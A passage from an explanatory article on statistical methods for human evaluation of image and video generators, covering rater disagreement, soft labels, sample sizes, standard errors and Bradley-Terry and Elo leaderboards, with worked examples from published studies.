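| Nearly equal outputs | Random variation shrinks, so a small real difference can show |
| Hard prompts | Individual slips average out, but knowledge that the whole pool lacks stays missing |
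| Vague criteria | The result settles on the pool's mix of interpretations |
| Different thresholds | Strict and lenient raters balance out if the evaluator assigns them at random |
| Taste and background | The result settles on the pool's mix of tastes |
| Carelessness | Random variation shrinks, but the winner's lead stays too small |

Suppose 70% of attentive raters prefer image A, but a fifth of all raters click at random. The expected share of votes for A is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50%, or 66%. A thousand more votes would make the estimate more precise but would not move it closer to 70%. If the careless raters instead always clicked the left image, and A always appeared on the right, A's expected share would be 56%.

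When raters disagree because of their backgrounds, collecting more votes can make the disagreement clearer. If South Asian raters tend to find an image harmful and other raters don't, a panel of five from each group may reach the same verdict by chance, but panels of 500 would be much more likely to reach different verdicts.

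## What is done with votes that disagree?

If three of five raters prefer image A and two prefer B, evaluators have to decide what to record for the pair before they can rank generators or train a preference model (a model that predicts human votes). Each option rests on an assumption about why raters disagree.

| Treatment | What happens to the 3–2 vote | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins, exactly as after a 5–0 vote | The size of the majority doesn't matter |
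| Extra raters | More people vote | Disagreement is mostly random error |
| Expert arbitration | A few experts decide | Experts can see an answer that raters missed |
| Discarding | The pair drops out of the data | Contested pairs have little to teach |
| Soft label | The record shows 60% for A | The raters represent the people whose preferences matter |
| One model per rater | All five votes stay separate | Each rater has a stable taste |

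Majority vote is the simplest way to resolve disagreement, but a small panel often gets the preference of the wider pool of raters wrong. If 60% of all potential raters prefer A, a panel of five will give B the majority 32% of the time.

### Fifteen raters and three rules

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *TIT-Score*, use a more elaborate procedure for LPG-Bench, a dataset that tests how well generators follow prompts averaging more than 250 words. Fifteen trained raters compared images from 13 generators and answered that the left image was better, the right image was better, or the two were tied. For each pair, the evaluators apply three rules in order:

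1. If at least 10 of the 15 raters (two thirds) give the same answer, that answer is the verdict.
2. Otherwise, the evaluators set the ties aside. If at least 8 raters picked an image, and at least 75% of them picked the same one, that image wins.
3. Otherwise, three senior experts vote and the majority decides. If all three give different answers, the verdict is a tie.

The paper gives a 7-6-2 split as an example of high disagreement. The outcome depends on which answer got which number of votes:

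| Votes for A / B / tie | Most common answer | Share of A among votes for an image | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 / 6 / 2 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 13 (54%) | Experts decide |
| 7 / 2 / 6 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 9 (78%) | A wins |
| 6 / 2 / 7 | 7 of 15 | 6 of 8 (75%) | A wins |

In the last row, "tie" is the most common answer, yet A wins with only 6 of the 15 votes because the 75% rule treats "tie" as an abstention. This makes sense if the raters who chose "tie" couldn't decide, but not if they looked carefully and found the images equally good.

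The paper calls 10 matching votes out of 15 a "strong consensus", but 15 people choosing between A and B at random would reach that number 30% of the time. So if two images are equally good and nobody uses the tie option, there is a fair chance that one will appear to win by consensus.

Expert arbitration is reasonable for LPG-Bench because raters judge prompt alignment, and an expert may notice a detail in a very long prompt that others missed. It is harder to justify for judgments of beauty, where the votes of three people replace those of fifteen. Suppose the raters split 5-5-5 and each expert is equally likely to give any of the three answers. The experts would then name a winner 52% of the time, although neither group has an overall preference.

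### Asking more people

In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) added raters only where the first ones disagreed. Three people scored each of about 40,000 images from 1 to 5 for prompt alignment. If the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, three more people scored the image. The final label is the average of all the scores.

An image with scores of 3, 3 and 4 therefore gets no more raters, while one with scores of 2, 3 and 4 gets three more. The money for extra ratings goes to the images whose average scores are least certain. If raters' errors are independent, doubling the number of raters reduces the standard error of the average by 29%.

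The extra ratings only make the average more precise, although Han and colleagues write that they further reduce disagreement between raters. If the original scores still count, the gap between the highest and lowest can only stay the same or grow. If a prompt has two reasonable readings, and half of the raters give a 1 and half give a 5, the average will settle near 3, a score that nobody gave. The rule also misses images on which the first three raters all made the same mistake.

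### Keeping only the clear pairs

For the preference model HPSv3, Ma and colleagues collected votes from 9 to 19 raters per pair and kept only newly annotated pairs with a confidence above 95% for training. This confidence differs from the share of raters who agree. In one published example, 8 of 9 raters (89%) gave the same answer and the confidence was 98%.

This kind of filter is much more reliable with at least nine raters. If raters chose at random, nine would split 8–1 or 9–0 only 4% of the time, while three would be unanimous 25% of the time. A dataset with three raters per pair could therefore keep only its unanimous votes and still contain many pairs on which people have no real preference.

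The confidence filter applied to 652,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs. Another 620,000 came from two older collections and Midjourney users' choices, without this filter. A separate model selected the remaining 250,000 from HPDv2, the previous version of the dataset. HPSv3's accuracy therefore doesn't show how much the filter helped.

Filtering the training data can be sensible, since a preference model may learn more from clear examples, but filtering the test data is riskier. The remaining pairs are easier, so the model's accuracy overstates how predictable people's preferences are. The 95.3% human agreement in *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, for example, comes from a filtered test set. LPG-Bench tested automatic measures only on the 12,832 pairs with a winner, about 82% of all possible pairs, so its results don't show whether a measure can recognize a tie.

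The effect is visible in TASTE, the dataset of graphic designs judged by panels of five designers. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to predict which design the panel's majority preferred. One version scores each image separately and picks the one with the higher score, while another processes both images together.

| Test pairs | Images scored separately | Images compared together |
|---|---|---|
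| All pairs | 58.3% | 61.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 67.7% | 65.3% |

Both versions look better on the unanimous pairs, and their ranking reverses. Only about one pair in six was unanimous, so the reversal may be due to chance. Still, a reader who saw only the second row would choose the other version and expect too much of it.

Evaluators can avoid this problem by reporting accuracy on all pairs as well as on the clear ones. HPSv3's accuracy ranged from 66.8% to 85.4% across four test sets. These sets also differ in their prompts, generators and raters, but the range shows that an accuracy figure means little without a description of the test pairs.

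### How accurate can a predictor be?

If people disagree, even an excellent model can't always predict a panel's verdict. In TASTE, a designer drawn at random from the panel is on the majority's side in all of the 5–0 votes (17.3% of pairs), 80% of the 4–1 votes (36.1%) and 60% of the 3–2 votes (46.6%):

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

Zhu and colleagues set a ceiling of 74.1% for a preference model. They describe this as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four, but the majority they use also includes the designer's own vote, so even designers who voted by coin toss would score 68.75%.

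Removing the designer's own vote gives a lower figure. Each designer is compared with the other four, and a 2–2 tie among those four counts as half a match.

- **5–0:** every designer matches the other four, so the rate is 100%.
- **4–1:** the four majority voters match and the fifth does not, so the rate is 80%.
- **3–2:** each of the three majority voters faces a 2–2 tie, and each of the two minority voters faces a 3–1 majority for the other image. The rate is (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0)/5, or 30%.

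The average is

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.3 = 0.602

With this correction, designers who chose at random would score 50%, as they should. The best trained model matched the majority on 61.1% of pairs, which is about the same as the corrected figure for a single designer. Zhu and colleagues conclude instead that the model is about 13 points below a single designer.

The two tests still differ. The model has to match the majority of five designers, which is steadier than the majority of four and never ends in a tie. The researchers also scored the model on the same held-out data they used to pick the best of several versions, which slightly inflates its score.

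It would be fairer to compare the model with a sixth designer, whose vote, like the model's, would not count toward the majority. No sixth designer took part, but the splits allow a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the share of all designers who prefer a given image varies from pair to pair according to a symmetric beta distribution, a bell-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When its width is set to match how often two designers agree, the curve reproduces the three observed splits to within half a percentage point. It implies that a sixth designer would match the panel's majority on about 61% of pairs.

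| Panel's vote | One of the five, own vote included | One of the five, against the other four | Sixth designer (estimate) | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 100% | 100% | 74% | 65.3% |
| 4–1 | 80% | 80% | 64% | 60.0% |
| 3–2 | 60% | 30% | 55% | 60.2% |
| All pairs | 74.1% | 60.2% | 61% | 61.1% |

By this estimate, the model predicts the panel about as well as another designer would, though it does worse than a designer on pairs where designers agree and better on pairs where they are divided. The corrected figure also puts the older preference model HPSv2.1, at 54.3%, about 7 points below a designer instead of 20.

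A model can in principle do better than any individual designer because its choices don't have to reflect one person's taste. Under the same assumption, a model that always picked the image most designers prefer would match the panel's majority on about 76% of pairs. It would miss the rest because five designers don't always vote like designers in general. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar limit of 76.7% by assuming that a perfect model gets every 5–0 and 4–1 vote right and picks at random on the 3–2 votes. The model therefore still has plenty of room for improvement, even though it performs about as well as one designer.

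### Keeping the vote share

A soft label records how the votes were divided instead of just the winner. For the 3–2 vote, the target is 0.6. If a preference model predicts that A wins with probability p, a common measure of its error (the cross-entropy loss) is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p)

Suppose 60% of raters prefer output A to output B, and a model predicts a probability p that a rater will prefer A. If the label records the vote share, the cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.6. A prediction of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, while an overconfident 0.95 has a loss of 1.23. If the label records only that A won, the loss is −ln p, and 0.95 has a much lower loss than 0.6 (0.05 against 0.51). Training on majority labels therefore pushes a model towards certainty even on pairs that divide people.

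Training on the five votes as separate examples has the same effect as training on the soft label, because their losses add up to five times the soft-label loss. Zhu and colleagues trained their models on separate votes and write that this gives about five times as much independent signal per pair. It gives each pair more weight, but the soft label already contains the same information.

In their tests, soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy. This is not very surprising, because accuracy depends only on which image the model favors, so giving image A a 0.51 or a 0.99 chance of winning scores the same if A wins. It would be more informative to check whether images that the model gives a 60% chance of winning do win about 60% of the time.

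Soft labels are also imprecise when few people vote. If the pool of raters is evenly divided, a sample of five will vote 4–1 or 5–0 on 37.5% of pairs, which gives a label of at least 0.8 or at most 0.2 when the true value is 0.5.

Ma and colleagues handle uncertainty in the model instead of in the labels. Their model, HPSv3, is trained on a single winner per pair but gives each image an average score and a margin of uncertainty. Adding the margin raised accuracy by 2.2 points on Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes from a website's users, and by 0.1 to 0.7 points on three other test sets.

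### A separate model for each rater

Averaging the votes makes little sense if raters have different but stable tastes. Peng and colleagues tested whether a model could learn individual tastes from the votes of their 20 app designers. They started with UIClip, a model that scores app screenshots, and trained a separate copy for each designer on 360 of that designer's votes. They compared these personal models with models trained on everyone's votes.

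| Model | Training votes | Picks the designer's choice | Also gets the strength right |
|---|---|---|---|
| UIClip before this training | 0 | 55.1% | 24.0% |
| Pooled | 360 | 56.7% | 32.8% |
| Pooled | 7,200 | 57.5% | 41.2% |
| Personal | 360 | 60.2% | 34.4% |

The personal models best predicted which screen a designer would choose, even against a pooled model with 20 times as many votes. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from differences in taste and not just noise. But the lead is only 2.7 points, and the test covers 120 votes per designer. If all designers had the same test pairs, those votes come from only about 20 prompts.

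The last column is harder to explain. Designers differed greatly in how often they answered "much better" instead of "better", which should give a personal model an advantage, yet the large pooled model outperformed it. Perhaps 360 votes are too few to learn when a designer chooses "much better" over "better".

Neither model predicted strength well. Designers chose the milder answer about 75% of the time. If the personal models had always predicted the milder answer, they would have been right about both choice and strength in roughly 45% of cases, assuming they picked the winner equally well for mild and strong preferences.

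Personal examples helped less when Peng and colleagues gave them to general-purpose models. GPT-5 matched the designer's choice 57.7% of the time without examples, 57.6% with eight examples labeled by the whole group, and 58.9% with eight labeled by that designer.

A personal model is most useful in a design tool that serves a known user. To rank generators for the public, evaluators still have to combine the individual predictions and decide how much each kind of taste should count. Learning someone's taste also takes time, since each designer spent about 90 minutes voting. Tastes may be less stable than the method assumes, because some designers changed their minds while deciding.

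### What wrong votes do in training

Random errors in votes shrink the lead of one image over another but don't normally reverse it. If each vote has a 10% chance of being flipped, every lead shrinks to 80% of its true size. An image that should win 90% of its comparisons wins 82%, and one that should win 50% still wins 50%.

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such errors matter when training the image generator FLUX.1-dev. For every prompt, the generator makes eight images and another model compares them in pairs. Each image's reward is its share of wins, and training makes high-reward images more likely. In the noisy version, the researchers flipped the result of each comparison with 10% probability. The table shows scores on three tests of how well the generator follows prompts.

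| Test | Before training | Trained normally | Trained with 10% flipped | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 69.46 | 67.92 | 81% |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 70.53 | 70.12 | 95% |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 51.85 | 51.03 | 78% |

The generator kept most of its improvement, likely in part because the method adjusts the rewards for each prompt to have the same average and spread. This cancels out the general shrinking of the leads and leaves only random scatter, much of which averages out over thousands of prompts.

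The researchers write that 10% noise roughly matches how often people disagree about images. If each vote has a 10% chance of being wrong, two raters disagree on 18% of pairs. That is close to the 16% disagreement, excluding ties, in Li and colleagues' evaluation of shape-trained models. But two TASTE designers disagree on about 42% of pairs. Random error alone would produce that much disagreement only if about 30% of votes were wrong, which would shrink every lead to about 40% of its true size. The experiment didn't test that much noise.

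The flipped comparisons also came from a model, not from people, and the flips did not depend on what was in the images. Human errors are often less random. If raters tend to overlook misspelled text or favor vivid colors, a model trained on their votes will learn the same biases.

Another experiment in *Pref-GRPO* suggests that consistent errors do more harm. The researchers trained the same generator to get high scores from the preference model HPSv2. The scores kept rising, but the colors became oversaturated and image quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. The generator's UniGenBench score fell from 61.30 to 58.77. Wang, Li and colleagues mainly blame the training method, which turns tiny differences in score into large rewards. But training with another scoring model, UnifiedReward, made the images unnaturally dark instead, so the kind of damage apparently depends on the scoring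 model's biases.

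## How many prompts and ratings does a reliable comparison need?

Random errors in votes average out, but the closer two generators are, the more votes this takes. If one generator would win 60% of votes in the long run, a few hundred are usually enough to show that it is ahead. If it would win only 51%, tens of thousands are needed. Reliability also depends on whether the votes cover many prompts or come from many raters looking at the same few.

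### Spending a fixed budget

In a side-by-side comparison of generators A and B, let a vote for A count +1, a vote for B −1 and a tie 0. The average vote is A's net win rate. With n prompts and k votes per prompt, all from different raters, its standard error (the typical size of the random error) follows from

SE² = σ_p²/n + σ_r²/(nk)

Here σ_p² is the variance between prompts. It arises because A may be better at portraits and B at lettering, and because the one image either model made for a prompt may be unusually good by chance. σ_r² is the variance between votes on the same prompt. Adding raters per prompt reduces only the error from σ_r², while adding prompts reduces the error from both.

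If the generators are evenly matched and nobody calls a tie, σ_p² equals kappa and σ_r² equals 1 − kappa. Suppose two raters agree on 65% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.3, and the evaluator can collect 3,000 votes. The table shows the errors in percentage points of net win rate.

| Prompts × votes per prompt | Error from prompts | Error from raters | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
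| 1,000 × 3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 300 × 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 × 30 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

The square of the total error is the sum of the squares of the rater and prompt errors, so the total is less than the two errors added together. The rater error is the same in every row because every row has the same total number of votes. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would stay above 1.7 points even if a million people voted on each one.

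By this formula, collecting one vote per prompt always gives the most precise result for a fixed number of votes. But the evaluator then can't measure agreement between raters, so it makes sense to collect several votes on a few hundred of the prompts. More raters per prompt are also the better choice when no other prompts matter, such as when a company wants a generator for 100 particular product pictures.

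### How close are the generators?

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for the number of votes. If a generator's true share of votes is 50% plus a margin δ, the number needed is about

n = 2.63/δ²

This gives a 90% chance of detecting the lead, using a test that produces a false winner in 5% of comparisons between equal generators. The calculation leaves out ties and assumes the votes are independent, for example because each prompt gets only one vote.

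| Share of votes won | Net win rate | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 points | 66 |
| 60% | 20 points | 263 |
| 55% | 10 points | about 1,050 |
| 52% | 4 points | about 6,600 |
| 51% | 2 points | about 26,000 |

Detecting a lead half as large takes four times as many votes. Collecting k votes per prompt instead of one also multiplies the total needed by about 1 + (k − 1) × kappa, which is 1.6 for three votes per prompt and a kappa of 0.3.

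Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes. In one worked example, a generator wins 56% of 50 votes, and the formula gives 731 votes. But with a pilot of 50 votes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%, so the number needed could be anywhere from 66 to practically unlimited. It seems safer to decide in advance on the smallest lead worth knowing about and use that for δ.

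Lee also argues that comparisons need fewer votes with carefully chosen prompts than with the prompts visitors type into an arena, because the chosen prompts produce larger leads. The evidence comes from chatbots and is mixed. Results varied less between prompts on the curated set, but the median margin was slightly smaller (28.5 points above an even split, against 32.1 in the arena).

In 2023, Otani and colleagues tested how the number of prompts affects generators' scores. They drew a random subset of their 1,000 COCO captions, recalculated each generator's average score, and repeated this 500 times. With few captions, the generators' score ranges overlapped widely, so a different choice of captions could easily have changed the ranking.

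The paper reports in one passage that consistent conclusions required more than 100 prompts, but in another it cites the same experiment for more than 500. The gaps between the generators probably explain the difference. The closest two were 0.37 points apart on fidelity but only 0.18 apart on alignment. If scores vary equally on both criteria, the smaller gap requires about four times as many prompts, so 100 for fidelity would mean about 420 for alignment. Neither 100 nor 500 is a general rule, and two leading generators of 2026 may well be closer than any of these were.

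Even 500 captions may be slightly too few. If the researchers drew captions without repeats, each draw of 500 contained half of the full set, so the results would look about 30% less variable than they would with new captions.

### How many raters per image?

Otani and colleagues also collected 60 ratings for each of 13 photographs and for each of the 13 images that Stable Diffusion made from their captions. Again 500 times, they drew a few of each image's 60 ratings at random and compared the averages. With so few ratings per image, the photographs usually scored higher on alignment, but sometimes the generated images did.

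This doesn't show that three ratings per image are too few in general, because 13 images with three ratings each give only 39 ratings in total. The main study also used three ratings per image, but it had 3,000 ratings per generator, and most of the rater error averaged out across images. The experiment used the same 13 captions throughout, so it couldn't measure the error from the choice of prompts.

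For small studies, Otani and colleagues recommend reporting statistical significance and an effect size such as Hedges's g, which is roughly the difference in average scores divided by the scores' standard deviation. They also suggest trusting only gaps above 0.5 points. This threshold is reasonable for a dozen images but far too strict for a thousand. Applying it to the main study would mean disregarding the photographs' 0.43-point lead over Stable Diffusion on alignment.

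Thomas et al. (2025), in *Generative Action Tell-Tales*, studied ratings of people's movements in generated videos. For the five videos with the most raters on each criterion, the standard deviation of the scores settled after about 9 or 10 raters, which they took as evidence that their average scores were reliable. But the standard deviation only measures how much raters differ, and the precision of the average also depends on the number of ratings. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 10 ratings has a standard error of 0.32 points, and halving that takes 40 ratings.

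Studies from other fields seem to disagree about whether a fixed number of ratings should be spread over more items or concentrated on fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), on machine translation, found that rating n documents once each gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for the same total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make results more reproducible.

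The two studies measure different things. In the second kind of study, a model produces a rating or label, and researchers score it by how well it matches a human panel's answers. The panel's answer on each item therefore has to be accurate, which takes many people if the aim is to match the whole spread of opinion. In a side-by-side comparison of images, the evaluator needs only the average across prompts, so an inaccurate verdict on one prompt matters little. The translation result is therefore probably the better guide for ranking image generators.

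### Raters who vote on many prompts

The formula for the standard error assumes that every vote comes from a different person. In practice, one rater votes on dozens or hundreds of prompts. If that rater likes vivid colors and generator A makes vivid images, all of those votes are biased towards A. Such leanings add a third term to the squared standard error, and more prompts don't reduce it. With R raters who vote equally often, the term is σ_b²/R, where σ_b² is the variance of the raters' leanings.

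If raters' personal net win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, a panel of 10 raters adds an error of 3.2 points. In the example with 3,000 prompts, the standard error would double from 1.8 to about 3.7 points. With 50 raters, it would be about 2.3 points.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) used real ratings of text to simulate comparisons between two models and measure the effect of ignoring who gave each rating. One set of simulations used 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy (the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when the analysis ignored who gave each rating and 0.045 when it kept track. For social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20, keeping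 track of the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

Lee, by contrast, found that correlations between votes made almost no difference in a chatbot arena. But that check grouped votes by prompt, not by rater, and more than 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, so it could hardly have detected a correlation.

### What large evaluations did

For *Imagen 3*, Google collected 366,569 ratings from 3,225 people of 71 nationalities in 2024. It considered 2,500 ratings per pair of generators a good compromise between cost and reliability. No one took part in more than 10% of the studies, and each rater gave about 2% of the ratings in a study. Each study therefore had about 50 raters, enough to keep any one person's taste from deciding the result.

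The 2,500 ratings were less informative on the small prompt sets. The standard errors below again assume a kappa of 0.3 and evenly matched generators.

| Prompt set | Prompts | Ratings per prompt | Standard error of net win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | 1,600 | 1.6 | 2.2 points |
| DrawBench | 200 | 12.5 | 4.2 points |
| DALL·E 3 Eval | 170 | 14.7 | 4.5 points |

On DALL·E 3 Eval, the top three generators' confidence intervals for prompt alignment overlapped. The three may have been equally good at those prompts, or 170 prompts may have been too few to separate them.

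Meta's 2024 tests of its video generator Movie Gen used 1,003 prompts for most comparisons. Each verdict was the majority of three votes, except for realness and aesthetics, which used six. To estimate the error, Meta had raters do the same comparisons four times on 381 of the prompts and calculated the standard deviation of the four net win rates. It was 5.1 points for overall quality and 2.5 for realness. Meta called a lead significant if it was more than two standard deviations, moderate if it was between one and two, and "on par" if it was below one. Movie Gen's 3.9-point lead over Kling 1.5 on overall quality was less than one standard deviation, so it counted as on par.

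Repeating an evaluation is a good way to measure how much raters' votes vary, and few developers do it. But Meta's raters saw the same videos each time, so the error bands leave out the variation between prompts. The bands are also imprecise, because with only four repeats the estimated standard deviation could easily be half the true value or one and a half times as large. If votes on different prompts were independent, coin tosses would produce a standard deviation of only 5.1 points on 381 prompts, the same as Meta found for overall quality. Perhaps the verdicts were nearly random, the raters in each repeat shared a leaning, or the estimate was too high.

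For motion, the main results give a band of 4.0 points for naturalness and 1.7 for completeness, but the appendix swaps the two. Movie Gen trails Runway Gen3 by 1.7 points on completeness, which is a moderate loss under the band in the main results and on par under the one in the appendix.

The bands are most misleading for the comparison with OpenAI's Sora, where Meta could use only the 158 videos OpenAI had published. Movie Gen's leads of 8.2 points on frame consistency and 11.6 on realness both counted as significant. With one verdict per prompt and 20% ties, the standard error for 158 prompts is about 7 points, so neither lead reaches two standard errors.

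### Is a lead of 1.17 points a lead?

Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) compares its image generator with four others on 1,000 prompts. Each generator made one image per prompt, and more than 100 professional evaluators judged whether HunyuanImage's was better, the same or worse. The report gives "relative win rates", which in this kind of test normally means wins minus losses, but no error estimates.

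The size of the error is easy to estimate. With one verdict per prompt, a share t of ties and a net win rate d,

SE = √((1 − t − d²)/n)

For 20% ties, 1,000 prompts and a lead of 1.17 points, this is √(0.7999/1,000), or 2.8 points.

| Rival | Net win rate | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 1.17 | 0.4 |
| Nano Banana | 2.64 | 0.9 |
| GPT-Image | 5.00 | 1.8 |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | 14.10 | 5.0 |

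Only the lead over Tencent's own earlier model is clearly too large to be chance. The lead over GPT-Image would pass the usual threshold of about two standard errors if at least 35% of verdicts were ties, and the lead over Seedream 4.0 would pass only if more than 96% were. Collecting several votes per prompt would help a little, but with the kappa of 0.3 used above, the choice of prompts alone would still leave an error of about 1.7 points. Tencent would have needed about 61,000 prompts to reliably detect a true lead of 1.17 points.

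Tencent concludes that its generator is "comparable to" the leading commercial ones, which is more careful than claiming it beat them. But as Lee points out, an inconclusive result doesn't by itself show that two generators are equally good. The 95% range for the net win rate against Seedream 4.0 runs from about −4 to +7 points, so the data don't show which is better. Someone who considers a 7-point difference unimportant can still call the two comparable.

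### Testing a difference

When two generators use the same prompts, a paired test is usually much more sensitive than comparing their average scores as if they came from separate studies. The evaluator subtracts one generator's score from the other's on each prompt, which cancels out the prompt's difficulty. If the two generators' scores vary equally and correlate at 0.5 across prompts, pairing halves the number of prompts needed. The generators' separate error bars can therefore overlap even when one is reliably better.

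Wiles and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that doesn't assume the scores follow a bell curve. It ranks prompts by the size of the difference between the two generators' scores, ignoring its direction, then adds up the ranks of the prompts each generator won. If the generators are equally good, the two sums should be similar. For side-by-side votes, they scored each prompt +1 or −1 depending on which generator the majority chose, and 0 for a tie. All the wins and losses then have the same rank, so the test depends only on how many prompts each generator won.

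On the existing prompts, SDXL had the highest average in all three single-image formats, but the researchers required a p-value below 0.001 to count a difference as significant, and they concluded that SDXL performed about as well as Muse. Such a strict threshold makes a false winner very unlikely, but it also makes a real difference easier to miss, so the result is weaker evidence that the two models were equal than it sounds.

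*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) includes a careful human evaluation of a method that checks an image against the prompt's requirements, then edits the image or generates a new one. Twenty-five volunteers compared the method's images with those from four alternatives on 200 DrawBench prompts, with three ratings per pair on both visual quality and alignment.

For each comparison, Mun and colleagues calculated a 95% bootstrap interval by resampling whole prompts, which kept each prompt's three ratings together. Resampling the 600 ratings separately would have treated three opinions about the same pair as if they came from different prompts. With a kappa of 0.3, that would have made the standard error about 21% too small.

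They tested significance separately with a sign test, which counts how many prompts each method won and ignores how large the wins were. They also applied the Holm correction because they made four comparisons on each criterion. If four independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 19%. The correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

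On alignment, Mun and colleagues' method had a 54.1% share against the unmodified generator, counting ties as half a win, with an interval of 50.1% to 58.0%. Taken alone, this result narrowly excludes an even split, but none of the comparisons was significant after Holm correction. Mun and colleagues note that the lack of significance does not establish that the methods are equivalent. If the true share were 54.1%, a single uncorrected test would need about 500 prompts to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, and a test at the strictest Holm threshold would need about 700.

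## How do votes become a leaderboard, and how far can public ones be trusted?

The statistical models that rank dozens of generators from votes are old and mostly work well. It is harder to know whether the right people voted on the right prompts. The operators of the two largest leaderboards changed their rules on both voters and prompts in 2025 and 2026.

### Why raw win rates mislead

A generator's win rate depends on which opponents it faced, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose three generators collect these votes:

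| Comparison | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 900 | 540 to 360 |
| A and C | 100 | 82 to 18 |
| B and C | 2,700 | 2,025 to 675 |

Generator A wins 60% of its direct comparisons with generator B, yet B wins 66% of all its votes and A only 62%. B looks better because most of its comparisons were with C, which is weak. An evaluator with three generators can avoid this by comparing every pair equally often, but a public leaderboard that adds new generators every week can't.

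### The Bradley-Terry model and the Elo scale

The Bradley-Terry model gives each generator a strength p, and the chance that generator i beats generator j is

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. In the example, strengths of 4.5 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C fit the votes almost perfectly. A then has a 4.5/7.5, or 60%, chance of beating B, and ranks first.

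Most leaderboards convert the strengths to the scale used for Elo ratings in chess, where R = 400 log₁₀ p plus a constant. The formula becomes

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i)/400))

| Gap in points | Chance that the higher-rated generator wins |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 10-point lead can separate first place from third on a crowded leaderboard, but a voter would hardly notice the difference. By Lee's formula, detecting such a lead reliably takes about 12,700 direct votes between the two generators.

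Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the operator has to set one generator's score as a reference point. Two leaderboards that use different reference generators can give the same generator scores of 1,195 and 1,422, even if the gaps between generators are the same on both.

In chess, the Elo system updates the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

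The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A generator rated 1,200 has an expected result of 0.64 against one rated 1,100, so with K = 32 it gains 32 × (1 − 0.64) = 11.5 points if it wins. The final ratings depend on the order of the games and on the choice of K. Order-dependent ratings make sense for chess players, whose skill changes, but a given version of a generator stays the same. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a study in which Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, while Bradley-Terry has no such settings. An "Elo score" on an image leaderboard in 2026 is therefore often a Bradley-Terry score on the Elo scale.

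The main weakness of Bradley-Terry is that it describes each generator with a single number. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the model has to predict that A usually beats C. But C might usually beat A if it is unusually good at what A is bad at.

In *GenAI Arena*, Jiang, Ku and colleagues (2024) suspected a related problem in their own leaderboard. The top video generator, T2V-Turbo, had lost more often than it won against second-ranked Stable Video Diffusion. They suggest that T2V-Turbo had collected too many "easy games" against weak opponents. Easy games inflate a raw win rate, but Bradley-Terry is designed to allow for them. A simpler explanation is chance, because T2V-Turbo had met most opponents only about ten times. A generator that would win 60% of votes in the long run still has about a one-in-six chance of winning fewer than half of ten votes.

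### Ties

The basic Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties. Jiang and colleagues work around this by counting each tie as half a win for both generators. Zhang and colleagues use an extension from 1967, the Rao-Kupper model, which adds a parameter θ for how readily raters call a tie:

- P(i wins) = p_i / (p_i + θp_j)
- P(j wins) = p_j / (θp_i + p_j)
- P(tie) = p_i p_j (θ² − 1) / ((p_i + θp_j)(θp_i + p_j))

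If θ is 1, ties never happen and the model is the same as Bradley-Terry. With θ = 1.5, two equally strong generators tie 20% of the time. If one is twice as strong as the other, it wins 57.1% of comparisons, loses 25% and ties 17.9%. Ties become rarer as the gap in strength grows, as expected if raters call a tie when they see little difference.

The choice between the two methods matters little if ties are rare. In the last example, the true gap is 120 points, and splitting the ties evenly gives 116.

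### Which pairs are worth judging?

Five generators can form 10 pairs, but 88 can form 3,828, so it helps to skip comparisons with an obvious winner. The information a vote gives about the gap between two generators is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that the stronger one wins. A vote between generators 400 points apart is therefore a third as informative as a vote between equally strong generators.

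The T2VHE protocol of Zhang and colleagues uses this idea. Software first scores all the videos, and raters start with 200 pairs whose automatic scores are close. They then work in batches. The program regularly re-estimates the generators' strengths with the Rao-Kupper model and skips pairs from generators whose estimated strengths are already far apart. It stops when the ranking has not changed for several batches.

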